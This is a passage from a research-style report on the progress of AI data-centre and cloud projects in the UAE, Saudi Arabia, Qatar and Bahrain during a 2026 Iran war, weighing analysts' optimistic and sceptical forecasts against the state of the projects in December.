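| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | G42, through Khazna | 200 MW | Third quarter of 2026 | Buildings finished, testing about to start |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | G42, through Khazna | 800 MW | About October 2028 | Builders preparing for the next phase |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | G42 | 4 GW | None | Plan under revision |
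| Ajman data centre, UAE | Khazna | 100 MW | December 2026 | Close to delivery |
| AWS region, UAE | AWS | Already open | – | Severely disrupted, repairs under way |
| Saudi national programme | Humain | 1.9 GW, then 6.6 GW | 2030, then 2034 | "On track", according to Humain |
| xAI data centre, Saudi Arabia | Humain and xAI | 500 MW | None | No opening date |
| AI Zone, Riyadh | Humain and AWS | Up to 150,000 chips | None | Up to 50 MW by 2028 |
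| AWS region, Saudi Arabia | AWS | Three availability zones | 2026 | Due in December 2026 |
| Microsoft region, Saudi Arabia | Microsoft | Three availability zones | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Not open on 28 November |
| AI joint venture, Qatar | Qai and Brookfield | $20 billion, no capacity given | None | Going ahead, according to Brookfield |
| AWS region, Bahrain | AWS | Already open | – | Offline, no reopening date |

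### The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the partners in Stargate UAE expected to finish the first 200 MW by the end of 2026 but had not settled the rest of the project, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 would pay for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate the data centre. That December Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, told a conference that the first 200 MW would be ready earlier, in the third quarter of 2026, as The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported. More than 5,000 people were already working on the site.

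Fattah and colleagues report that construction continued through the war, with extra measures to protect workers during the worst of the fighting. In June the campus was still expected to start operating before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). By early September Khazna was promising to deliver the 200 MW in the fourth quarter. The project had therefore missed Al Mubarak's date but could still meet the original one.

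The war is a plausible cause of this short delay, because it held up equipment shipments and made skilled workers reluctant to come. But Al Mubarak may just have been too optimistic. Two months before that speech, G42 had promised only "2026 delivery".

On 8 December Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings and that they were entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Commissioning means testing a building's power and cooling before anyone relies on them. Engineers start each transformer, pump, chiller and generator separately, then run them all together. They use load banks, large heaters that draw as much electricity and give off as much heat as the future computers. Finally, they cut the mains supply to check that the batteries and generators take over and the cooling keeps running.

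A hall can safely run at full power only after these tests. Technicians also have to install the cabinets, connect the cables and test the cluster, though they can start in one hall while engineers are still testing another. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle delivered the first cabinets of chips in June 2025, and OpenAI was running early work on them by July. Abu Dhabi might therefore have some computers working before the end of December, but probably not the full 200 MW.

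"Delivery" can also mean different things to the developer and the tenant. Khazna delivers a data centre when it hands over a working building, so it could keep its promise by doing that in December even if OpenAI had to wait until well into 2027 for all the chips to run.

Independent evidence about the site is thin. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an online tracker from the research group Epoch AI, updated on 18 November, lists 0 MW in operation. But its newest satellite image dates from November 2025, when the two buildings were only partly built, so the zero is a forecast. The same forecast had both buildings operating by 1 December, which was a little too early. Epoch AI estimates that this part of the project costs $7.6 billion, including chips, and will have the computing power of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

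### The remaining 800 MW and the Stargate name

Some reports use "first phase" to mean the 200 MW and others use it to mean the whole gigawatt, which makes progress look faster than it is. Four-fifths of Stargate UAE has yet to be built. In October 2025, G42 expected to complete the full 1 GW within three years, or by about October 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

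Epoch AI's central estimate of January 2028 is more optimistic. In its fastest scenario, builders start eight more 100 MW buildings together in December 2025 and finish them in a year and a half. The central estimate adds some months for staggered starts. But in December 2026 Khazna was only beginning to bring in contractors, workers and machinery for the next phase. The first two buildings took 18 months from land clearing to the end of construction. If work on all eight started in January 2027 and went equally fast, it would finish around the middle of 2028, leaving three months for testing and installation before G42's deadline. With staggered starts, the last buildings would probably not be running until 2029.

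The war can explain only part of the gap between the two stages. The satellite image from November 2025, three months before the first strikes, showed no clear sign of work on further buildings. Builders may have planned to start in spring 2026 and then waited because of the fighting, but G42 has not published a start date that would settle this. The war's effect on the other 4 GW of the campus is clearer, because Iranian attacks have led officials to reconsider where to put it.

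Delaying the buildings does not reduce the eventual computing capacity and may increase it. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to do eight times as much computing as the first 200 MW, using only five times as much power, because the later halls will get newer and more efficient chips. Chips should also be easier to obtain than Epoch AI assumes. Its tracker refers to reported agreements that would give G42 or Oracle about 100,000 advanced chips a year, which would fill a gigawatt in roughly five years. But OpenAI and Oracle have not needed licences for chips in the UAE since July, and G42 will not need them until April 2027.

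The campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to Fattah and colleagues. OpenAI has also dropped the name from newer projects and pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad. Other evidence suggests that the name change is not the start of a withdrawal from Abu Dhabi. In late October G42 was still describing a site that OpenAI and Oracle would operate, with the other original partners, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, also involved, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The owners may also be glad to lose the name because Iran has used it in a threat.

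It is less clear who else will use the campus. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export AI services and has said that its network connections could reach about four billion people, but EconoTimes points out that G42 has named no overseas customers and forecast no export revenue. There will be some demand at home. In April the government set a target of using AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

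### Ajman and other sites in the UAE

Khazna's data centre in Ajman, a small emirate north-east of Dubai, is the clearest example of a long delay that the war did not cause. The company announced it in October 2024. S&P Global (2025) describes a site with 20 halls of 5 MW each, which would make it Khazna's largest until the Abu Dhabi campus opens. It uses liquid cooling, so it can hold the densest AI cabinets.

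Khazna first said that construction would take 15 months. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* infers a target of about the third quarter of 2025, because construction had begun before the announcement. But by the spring of 2025 the company had moved the end of the first stage to December 2026, as DatacenterDynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* reported. The schedule had therefore slipped by more than a year before the war. The project seems to have kept to the new date through nine months of war, since Nagraj reported on 8 December that Khazna was about to deliver it.

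Khazna's first large AI data centre, in Ajman, ran more than a year late without any missile attacks, so a delay of one quarter at its second, the Abu Dhabi campus, is hardly proof of serious damage from the war.

In November 2025 Microsoft and G42 announced another Khazna project, which is easy to confuse with Stargate UAE because it is the same size. It would add 200 MW in several places across the UAE, and the companies expected the first of this capacity before the end of 2026. Khazna's December announcement covered Ajman and the Abu Dhabi campus, so it does not show whether this project is on time.

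At least one company is planning a new site despite the war. Centix Global AI has signed a framework agreement for the first part of a 200 MW AI campus in Al-Ain, an inland city in Abu Dhabi emirate, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026). A framework agreement usually sets the terms for later contracts without committing anyone to pay for a whole building. The plan shows interest, but it is much weaker evidence of future capacity than a finished hall in Ajman.

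### Humain's targets in Saudi Arabia

Humain planned to have 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034. In September the company told Fattah and colleagues that it was moving ahead with more than 6 GW and that its roll-out was on track despite the war. Their article gives no figure for Humain's current operating capacity, so the claim is hard to test.

Humain's near-term plans were smaller. In August 2025 it said it had started building in Riyadh and Dammam and expected to open up to 100 MW at each site in the first half of 2026. In January 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed in outline to provide up to $1.2 billion for as much as 250 MW. That is $4.8 million per megawatt, or about 40% of what Epoch AI estimates it costs to build a data centre in the United States, excluding chips. Humain would need other funding for the rest of the building costs and probably for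 most of the chips.

Even if Humain had all 250 MW running by the end of 2026, it would have to add about 410 MW a year to reach its 2030 target, and then almost 1.2 GW a year until 2034. Abu Dhabi, which started with more money and a more experienced builder, has taken 18 months to construct buildings for 200 MW. Humain's 2034 target was therefore very ambitious even before the war, which would be only one possible reason for missing it.

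The largest Saudi project is a 500 MW data centre for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Humain and xAI announced it in November 2025 with Nvidia as the chip supplier, but gave no opening date. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, it would need some 250,000 chips, seven times the 35,000 in Humain's first American licence. In July the US government exempted xAI from export licences for sites in the UAE but not in Saudi Arabia. If the Saudi site is empty in 2027, the reason might therefore be export licences more than Iranian missiles.

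Humain has made several such announcements, and adding them together would exaggerate the Saudi plans. The chip designer AMD and the network company Cisco agreed to join it in a venture of up to 1 GW by 2030, starting with 100 MW. That venture and xAI's 500 MW would together make up nearly four-fifths of the 1.9 GW Humain planned for 2030.

Amazon now has a date for its part in the plans, but the first step looks small. In November 2025 AWS and Humain spoke of running up to 150,000 AI chips in a purpose-built "AI Zone" in Riyadh. These would need roughly 150 to 300 MW, depending on the mix of chips. In September 2026 the two companies promised up to 50 MW by 2028, according to the Saudi communications ministry's notice *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (MCIT, 2026). The zone will have Nvidia chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips, for both training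 and inference.

In its notice, the ministry calls this an expansion of the partnership. It could equally be a slower start, since 50 MW is between a sixth and a third of the earlier figure. But the 150,000 chips had no deadline, and AWS may add more after 2028. AWS has not linked the smaller figure to the war.

### The Saudi cloud regions

AWS announced a Saudi cloud region in March 2024 and promised to open it in 2026. The region would have three availability zones and cost more than $5.3 billion. In September, six months after drones hit its buildings in the UAE, AWS still planned to open the Saudi region in December.

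AWS plans to invest more than $10.3 billion in Saudi Arabia in total, its Middle East manager told Al-Eqtisadiah (*أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية .. ومنطقة سحابية في ديسمبر*, 2026). This probably combines the $5.3 billion for the cloud region with the $5 billion or more that AWS and Humain promised for the AI Zone in May 2025. If so, the total contains only promises made before the war. At Soliman's estimate of $30–50 billion per gigawatt, the AI Zone's first 50 MW would cost $1.5–2.5 billion, so the $5 billion could also fund later expansion.

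Microsoft's Saudi cloud region has taken longer. The company announced it in February 2023, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft to launch Saudi cloud region*. Builders had finished all three sites by December 2024, when Microsoft (2024) expected to open them in 2026. In February 2026, shortly before the war, Microsoft (2026) scheduled the opening for the fourth quarter. On 31 August it narrowed this to November.

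The region does not seem to have opened in November as planned. On 28 November, Microsoft's official list, last updated on 22 November, still marked it "coming soon", according to ifynx's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), a status check by a software developer with Saudi clients. As ifynx says, this does not prove a delay, because companies often update such pages only on opening day, and two days of the month remained. In August, a moderator on Microsoft's help forum had warned that the fourth quarter was a target, not a confirmed date.

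Most of the wait had nothing to do with Iran, whatever happened in the last days of November. The buildings were finished more than a year before the war, and Microsoft has kept to the quarter it chose in peacetime. A cloud region also needs servers, network links, security approvals and hundreds of software services that must work together. The Abu Dhabi site also needs more than buildings, but with one main tenant and one main type of work, it should take less time than a public cloud.

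Microsoft's Saudi cloud region is in Dammam, on the Gulf coast near Bahrain, so it is about as exposed to Iranian weapons as the AWS sites that Iran has already hit. Google has had a region in the same city since 2023. Oracle has one region in Riyadh and another in Jeddah, on the Red Sea, so a bank can keep a distant backup without breaking a rule against sending data abroad. AWS's customers in the UAE did not have that option in March, and Microsoft lists no partner region for its Saudi region.

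### Qatar

Qatar's main promise is a $20 billion joint venture, which Qai and Brookfield announced in December 2025 without publishing a capacity in megawatts or a completion date. By Soliman's estimate, $20 billion would pay for 400 to 670 MW, including chips. If the money covered only construction, it would pay for about 1.7 GW at Epoch AI's American price. Both figures are below the several gigawatts that the announcement seemed to imply.

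The partners also said they would invest in Qatar and selected other countries. Brookfield has confirmed since the war began that the venture will go ahead, but the venture could still build mostly abroad. This flexibility is useful to a state whose economy has shrunk by about a sixth, but it makes the $20 billion a poor guide to how much computing Qatar itself will have.

The project has no site or date, so nobody can say that it is late. The war has given both partners reasons to wait, including the damage at Ras Laffan, the loss of export income and Qatar's dependence on the strait for heavy equipment. But the venture was less than three months old when the fighting started, and large data centres often spend longer than that in planning. The first good evidence of progress would be a construction contract in Qatar or an order for transformers.

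Qatar already has a major cloud region. Microsoft's *Azure regions list* still included Doha in June as a region with availability zones, along with Dubai and a smaller site in Abu Dhabi that Microsoft restricts to uses such as disaster recovery. The listing shows only that Microsoft had not withdrawn the Doha region. These data centres mainly do ordinary cloud work and are far smaller than what Qai and Brookfield plan.

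### Bahrain

Bahrain has lost the most, although it had announced nothing on the scale of Abu Dhabi's campus or Humain's programme. It hosted Amazon's first AWS region in the Gulf. In 2018, to attract foreign customers, Bahrain passed a law that lets foreign parties keep data stored there under the laws of their home countries. The war destroyed the main facility Bahrain could offer those customers, and no other project in the table has been delayed so clearly by Iran.

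For Bahrain, AWS has published only a general long-term commitment and a promise of an update in early 2027. It has not announced a plan to rebuild or a decision to leave. It has been more definite about the UAE, where it says it is already replacing damaged equipment. The difference may reflect the heavier damage in Bahrain, where Iran attacked again in April and July, or a decision to make repairs in the more valuable market first.

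The new Saudi region also weakens the commercial case for rebuilding in Bahrain. In 2019 Bahrain was the natural choice for AWS's Saudi customers who could store data outside the kingdom. Even without the war, they would have had less reason to use it after 2026. Bahrain's own market is small, with about 1.6 million people.

AWS has reasons to stay. Bahrain's government built its services around the cloud after 2017, and some of its data may have to remain in the country. A smaller site could serve government agencies, with backups across the causeway in Saudi Arabia. But AWS is unlikely to spend heavily on new buildings while Iran is naming data centres as targets. Even if it decides in early 2027 to rebuild, the region might not be working for another year or two.

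### What the companies have said

Most American companies have said little about their Gulf projects since February, and their few statements have been reassuring. Nvidia said in October that its Middle East plans "have not changed". OpenAI has reported "good progress" in the UAE. In September Microsoft declined to comment to Fattah and colleagues, and Amazon pointed them to its service updates, which told customers to avoid the damaged parts of its network.

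These statements are weak evidence because they are general. Nvidia does not say which plans it means or when it will carry them out. It also risks less than a developer, since it sells the chips and usually does not own the building. Khazna went further, telling Fattah and colleagues in September, "We have not seen any slowdown in customer demand or confidence." It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it gave a delivery date in the same statement, and three months later the buildings were up.

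Microsoft made the largest new financial promise in September, when it said it would spend more than $10 billion in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE through 2030, according to TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026). If all of that went into AI computing, it would buy about 200 to 330 MW at Soliman's estimate. But the figure includes operating costs, such as salaries and electricity, as well as construction and equipment.

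Some of the money may not be new either. In November 2025 Microsoft had already promised to spend $7.9 billion in the UAE between 2026 and 2029. If the $10 billion includes that sum, a little over $2 billion is left for the other three countries and for the UAE in 2030. The announcement would still matter, because Microsoft would be keeping its earlier promise after seeing what had happened to Amazon.

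Kuwait's place in the plan is the hardest to judge. Microsoft and the Kuwaiti government announced in March 2025 that they intended to create a cloud region there. Microsoft's list of cloud regions in June 2026 did not include it, even as "coming soon". But the list also left out the Saudi region, which was due to open five months later.

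## The dispute over whether the Gulf keeps its advantage

Most of the Gulf's large AI projects are still going ahead, but analysts disagree about whether the region has kept its advantage, partly because they mean different things by it. The optimists mostly argue that Gulf governments will keep building data centres, which they may do because they want an AI industry, even if the centres would be cheaper or safer elsewhere. The sceptics mostly doubt that enough foreign companies will keep coming, since a company that can rent computing in Abu Dhabi, Texas or Malaysia will choose Abu Dhabi only if it is the better deal.

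### Alexander's seven strengths

Alexander's April paper for the Baker Institute makes the most detailed case for optimism. It lists seven strengths of the Gulf: political leadership, capital, electricity, talent, location, business conditions and international partnerships. He argues that the other six would not have been enough without political leaders who took an early interest in AI. He cites Kuwait as evidence, since it has similar resources to its neighbours but has lagged far behind them.

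Alexander also thinks AI suits the Gulf's economies. Migrants hold about 78% of private-sector jobs in Oman and 99% in Qatar. If AI took over many of these jobs, the workers would have to leave, so the Gulf states would see less unemployment among their own citizens than most countries would. State oil companies already report large gains from AI. Aramco put its gains at $1.8 billion in 2024, though Alexander advises some scepticism about such claims. These benefits explain why the rulers want AI, but they are a weaker reason to build gigawatts of data centres at home, because Aramco could get much of the same benefit from computers in another country.

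After the war began, Alexander added a section on the risk of attack, damaged confidence, tighter capital and relations with other countries. The war affects some of the seven strengths he identifies more than others.

Of the Gulf's advantages, leadership suffered least from the war. Alexander suggests that the war may even have made the rulers more committed to AI, because losing oil exports strengthened the case for other industries and the use of AI in the fighting made the technology look more strategic.

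Business conditions and talent suffered more, since both depend on outsiders believing that the Gulf is safe. In 2025 the Swiss business school IMD ranked the UAE fifth and Qatar ninth among 69 economies for competitiveness. The war did not change the low taxes or quick permits that help explain those rankings, but Alexander writes that the business environment was also "rooted in perceived stability". He also reports the slump in technology recruitment. His opening summary includes talent among the region's strengths, but his concluding list omits it without explanation.

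Alexander expects the richer states' reserves to outweigh their losses. This has been truer of Abu Dhabi than of Saudi Arabia. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund was limiting spending by the companies it owns and scaling back its "giga-projects", which include the new city of Neom. The problems with these projects predate the war, as the fund disclosed an $8 billion writedown on them in August 2025.

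The cutbacks also weaken one of Alexander's answers to the danger of attack, which is to build farther from Iran. He considers a planned 1.5 GW data centre at Neom, in north-western Saudi Arabia, the best-placed site against attacks from either Iran or Yemen, but Neom's owner is short of money for the scheme.

Alexander's added section does not reconsider the Gulf's electricity supply. He wrote it before the drone attack at the Barakah nuclear plant in May, and probably before the damage to the Habshan gas plant in April. The omission has mattered less than it might have, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia have so far avoided long power shortages.

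Alexander was half right about international partnerships. He predicted that the Gulf states would not break with Washington over AI, and that Washington might make chips easier to buy to keep their goodwill. Three months later it did so for the UAE. But he also counted the Gulf's ties with both the United States and China as a strength, and the UAE has been giving up that balance to rely more on its relationship with Washington. Soliman reports that in early May the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, told an AI conference that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying". Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the UAE and Qatar deepened their cooperation with Washington in November as the Trump administration tried to reduce China's advantage in technology.

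The war may also have damaged the business of "digital embassies", which Alexander describes with some enthusiasm. In January 2026 G42 launched a scheme that would let a foreign government keep its data and run its software in G42's data centres while retaining full legal authority over both. Estonia put its own data embassy in Luxembourg partly because Luxembourg is safe. A government that wants a backup in case of war at home has little reason to put it in a country that is itself under attack.

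### How the war would have to end

Alexander is optimistic, but he writes that the confidence of investors and migrants will depend "above all" on how the war ends. In his worst scenarios, Iran becomes unstable, or the United States and Israel bomb it every so often to stop it rebuilding its weapons. Either would leave the Gulf states under a lasting threat of attack and raise the cost of shipping and insurance. He thinks confidence could return quickly if the war ends with a credible agreement, or with a general sense that it was too damaging to repeat.

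By December neither good outcome had happened. The June agreement lasted about three weeks. The United States bombed Iran heavily in July and has bombed it more lightly several times since. In early August Fortune described a "familiar pattern" in which Trump threatened a massive attack and then pulled back, while Iran warned its Gulf neighbours that they would be targets if the bombing resumed. This is close to Alexander's scenario of periodic bombing, although nobody can yet say that it is permanent.

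Construction in Abu Dhabi nevertheless continued, probably because Alexander's condition applies only to some of the people involved. G42 and Khazna answer to Abu Dhabi's rulers and can build without waiting for confidence to return. The signs of weak confidence come mostly from people who can choose whether to take part, such as private developers, foreign lenders and engineers with job offers elsewhere. Alexander's forecast for state projects has therefore been largely right even without a peace settlement, but in his conclusion he also described the war's effects as "short-term uncertainties", which no longer fits after nine months.

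### Soliman's argument from fundamentals

Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, is more confident than Alexander. In his May article he bases his case on capital, energy and geography, and says the war has changed none of them. He repeated the argument in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, published on 16 July in the American magazine Foreign Policy (Soliman (2026)). He was answering people in Washington who wanted to move AI work from the Gulf to safer places. In its summary, the magazine says that attacks might raise costs but the Gulf's "energy profile is unmatched" (Foreign Policy (2026)).

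The July article is an opinion piece by an analyst who had already made the same case in May, though it is sometimes counted as a separate endorsement. The Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad's *هجمات إيران لن تُعطل الطموح الخليجي في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) presented it as a lengthy report by Foreign Policy. In April, the magazine had published a more worried article, Atalan's *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf’s AI Boom* (2026), which said the war had "ended the illusion" that Gulf data centres were insulated commercial assets.

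Soliman supports his point about geography by noting that the Gulf is about 2,000 kilometres from Mumbai, while the American state of Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, is about 13,000 kilometres away. He estimates that a signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 milliseconds from the US East Coast. That difference is small for much of what AI does. A chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer, so few people would notice a tenth of a second. The difference matters more for live translation and video games, two of the examples Alexander gives. For Indian users, though, a data centre in Mumbai would be faster than one in the Gulf or Virginia.

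His historical comparisons are less convincing. Taiwan built the world's most advanced chip industry under threat of invasion, and South Korea began a state-led industrial drive after the United States said in 1969 that it would withdraw some of its troops. Both countries faced threats rather than strikes on their industries. Ukraine is a closer match because its defence companies have grown during years of Russian attacks. But those companies had an obvious customer in Ukraine's army, while a data centre in Abu Dhabi needs customers who could go elsewhere.

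Soliman argues that the Gulf should copy how Kyiv protected its digital infrastructure, according to another Foreign Policy summary. But Ukraine did so partly by moving much of its government data out of the country, which also supports the people Soliman was answering.

Soliman also cites the Gulf's air defences in his argument. He counts 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones that Iran launched up to 6 May, about 95% of which did not hit anything, and concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible". The other 403 did hit something, and Iran needed only a few hits to disable Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain and cripple the one in the UAE.

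Five days after the Foreign Policy article appeared, Iran fired cruise missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain. The attack is consistent with Soliman's argument, since he expected more attacks and wanted governments to plan for them. In May he had recommended spreading computing over several sites, building spare power and cooling, and including defences in the design from the start. The revised plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, as The Straits Times described it in September, includes all three measures.

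His most important concession is that hyperscalers answer to shareholders who dislike damaged buildings and long outages. In May most hyperscalers were saying little. Soliman points out that Gulf states often provide the capital for a project to persuade an American company to join, which greatly reduces the company's risk. That helps explain why so few companies have left. It also means the Gulf is paying to keep them, so its advantage costs more than it did before the war.

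### Other optimists

Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks told Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything* that the war might affect some outside investment, but not for long. He said the Saudis were looking well beyond the war, and that owners should assess threats "as a military planner would". Whyte can see which projects his clients are pursuing, but he seems to have followed the attacks less closely. He said a drone had hit "at least one data center", although Amazon had reported damage at three sites two months earlier.

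DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026), a consultancy's forecast from the second week of the war, also expected American-led investment to be resilient over the long term. In the same month Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in a CNN interview quoted by Egypt Independent that he felt "as bullish as I ever have" about long-term investment in the Middle East. His confidence deserves some weight because AWS buildings had just burned, but he also had customers in the region to reassure.

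Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks the Gulf states are unlikely to reverse their AI drive completely. He says in RUSI's *Iran and the Middle East* that the incentives behind it "remain for now".

### The case against

The sceptics accept that the Gulf has gas and money, but argue that customers also pay a data centre for reliability, and that cheap power is of little use to a bank or an AI company when the site is down. Tenants sign contracts for ten years or more, so they have to judge the danger over that whole period and can learn little from a ceasefire that holds for a few months.

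Aalok Mehta of CSIS said the conflict had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf", The Next Web reports. Joseph Farsakh, another CSIS analyst, asks how a company's directors could responsibly approve a ten-year commitment in a place under threat from missiles and drones. In *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, Jesse Marks writes that these ambitions are "inseparable from the stability of the broader Middle East", which the Gulf states cannot control. They had tried hard to prevent the war and suffered its effects anyway. Alexander's original list leaves out this risk, which even an excellent government cannot remove by itself.

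Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, who co-wrote the study of the UAE's AI workforce, told CNBC that the war had put AI infrastructure "on the literal front lines". She expected future sites to need stronger buildings or underground halls, and thought the Gulf states might build some abroad. The UAE and Humain have since adopted some of these measures. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company was spreading its data centres across Saudi Arabia and "hardening" them because of the war, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*.

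Investment banks were more worried about competition. Mayank Maheshwari of Morgan Stanley thought hyperscalers could divert projects to Asia. In a note written in April, after the first strikes, Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE as the third and fourth most attractive places in the world to develop data centres, behind Virginia and Texas. But he also warned that the war could squeeze investment both in the Gulf and abroad.

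DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news company, made the bleakest forecast, writing in March that exposing AI infrastructure to the region's tensions was "likely untenable" for the technology giants. Most sceptics were much milder. Farsakh and Alexander agree on whether Gulf governments would keep building.

The Emirati government has given money to the Middle East Institute, CSIS and the Atlantic Council, but their analysts reached different conclusions, so funding does not explain who took which side.

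### What the May coverage relied on

Much of the coverage in late May drew on one report, *The Middle East war is testing the Gulf's ambitions*, by the American business channel CNBC. CNBC spoke to Ray and Mehta, and to several companies with money at stake, including KKR, Humain and G42. G42 said its "conviction has only deepened". Mark Richards, the lawyer who said decisions were taking longer, works on such deals and has less reason to favour either side. Of the companies whose decisions mattered most, Google and Microsoft declined to comment and Cisco and Oracle did not reply.

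The best-known evidence of a retreat was the pause at Pure Data Centre Group. An Iranian missile or drone had damaged one of the company's data centres, according to *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026), a report from late April. "No one's going to run into a burning building," said Pure's chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek. His account is good evidence of how a strike affects a developer's plans, but he was speaking for one company, and Pure is not a hyperscaler, although the headline refers to "Big Tech".

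Many articles then mentioned the pause. Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom* argues that it reflects how the whole industry thinks about finance, because large data centres take many years to repay their cost. The reasoning is sound, but no other developer is known to have announced a similar pause, and the repeated coverage made the evidence look broader than it was.

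*How geopolitical instability could reshape Gulf datacentre investments and sovereign AI strategies*, an article in the British technology magazine Computer Weekly, has even narrower sourcing. It attributes several forecasts to "experts" and "industry observers" but names only one, Mehdi Paryavi of the International Data Center Authority. Paryavi predicted "a new premium on investments in the region" and advised every operator to spread its work over more locations. His organisation advises data-centre operators and trains their staff, so it could gain from the extra work this would create. His best point is that people stay nervous after a danger has passed, so even a good peace agreement might not bring investors back at once.

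EnterpriseAM, whose own website had gone down with AWS, still concluded that the case for investing was intact. It estimated that investors were backing more than $80 billion of data centres in the region. Its main worry was that clustering data centres together, which makes building in the Gulf cheap and fast, also creates a "single point of failure".

In June, DW, Germany's international broadcaster, quoted the Gulf researcher Sebastian Sons as saying that the UAE had come through the financial crisis and the pandemic by reinventing itself. He expected serious damage only if the conflict lasted a long time and the UAE could not adapt. The conflict has now lasted a long time, but the UAE is adapting its largest project.

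The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National published the most optimistic account. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reported that speakers at a forum thought major companies "aren't going to walk away". The newspaper's owner, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, chairs Mubadala, which co-founded MGX.

Whatever their headlines suggested, most of these outlets expected the plans to survive but to cost more, take longer and carry more risk. The Next Web said this outright.

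### How the predictions had fared by December

| Prediction | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk becomes untenable for technology giants | DIGITIMES | No known cancellation of a large AI project in the Gulf |
| Data centres take longer to build | The Next Web | Short delay to the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, longer ones likely for the rest |
| Data centres cost more | The Next Web, Computer Weekly | Almost certainly right, but nobody has published the extra cost |
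| Hyperscalers divert projects to Asia | Maheshwari | No documented case |
| The threat of attack persists if the war ends badly | Alexander | Iran hit two Amazon sites in July and was still threatening others in December |
| Washington eases chip exports to keep the Gulf's goodwill | Alexander | Done for the UAE, but not for the other five Gulf states |
| Gulf states seek more independence from Washington | CSIS | Not in AI, where the UAE and Qatar have moved closer |
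| A long war shrinks Qatar's and Kuwait's economies by up to 14% each | Goldman Sachs, cited by CSIS | The IMF expects falls of 15.6% and 16.7% |

The nearest thing to a cancellation was in Kenya, where DW reports that a $1 billion data-centre project fell through in May. This is probably the geothermal-powered site that G42 and Microsoft announced in 2024. Alexander had already described that project as apparently on hold, so the war may have had little to do with its failure.

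The delays are harder to attribute to the war, since Khazna's Ajman site was already late before it began. The strongest case for a link is the 4 GW of capacity beyond Stargate UAE, which officials are redesigning because of the attacks.

The need for interceptors, thicker concrete and spare cooling plant has almost certainly raised costs, and Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* describes a "repricing of risk" by insurers. Alexander suggests that this may not put the Gulf at much of a disadvantage, because cheap drones threaten data centres everywhere and protection could become a normal expense worldwide. That is plausible for nets and stronger roofs, but much less so for missile defences, which a data centre in Texas does not need.

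Maheshwari's prediction about Asia is the hardest to judge, because such moves could happen without any announcement. Soliman makes a good argument against it. Much of Asia depends on Gulf oil and gas, so the closure of the strait also damaged the energy supply of the places Maheshwari expected to benefit. Australia, a large gas exporter, is an exception.

Europe may have gained more than Asia. In March Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* predicted that businesses would store data in more places and that Europe would benefit, while the UAE would stay active partly by building abroad. Some of AWS's displaced customers did move to Europe. Semafor had also reported that G42 had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. Abu Dhabi can therefore remain a large AI investor even if its own territory becomes less appealing.

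The renewed strikes were the most severe test of the optimists' case, but companies reacted less strongly than the sceptics might have expected. Within about six weeks of the July attack, Amazon had confirmed that its Saudi region would open in December, and Microsoft had scheduled its own for November. In May, Soliman had written that much would depend on a lasting agreement between the United States and Iran. The two companies went ahead without one, although they were mostly confirming plans from before the war, and the amounts of new AI computing were small.

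Finding customers remains the largest uncertainty. Humain said in September that it might launch its global investment fund by the end of the year, at a larger size than the $10 billion first planned. Fortune reports that the fund will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. Humain would in effect be paying for some of its own demand. That could fill the first few halls, but a programme of more than 6 GW needs tenants who would come without the investment.
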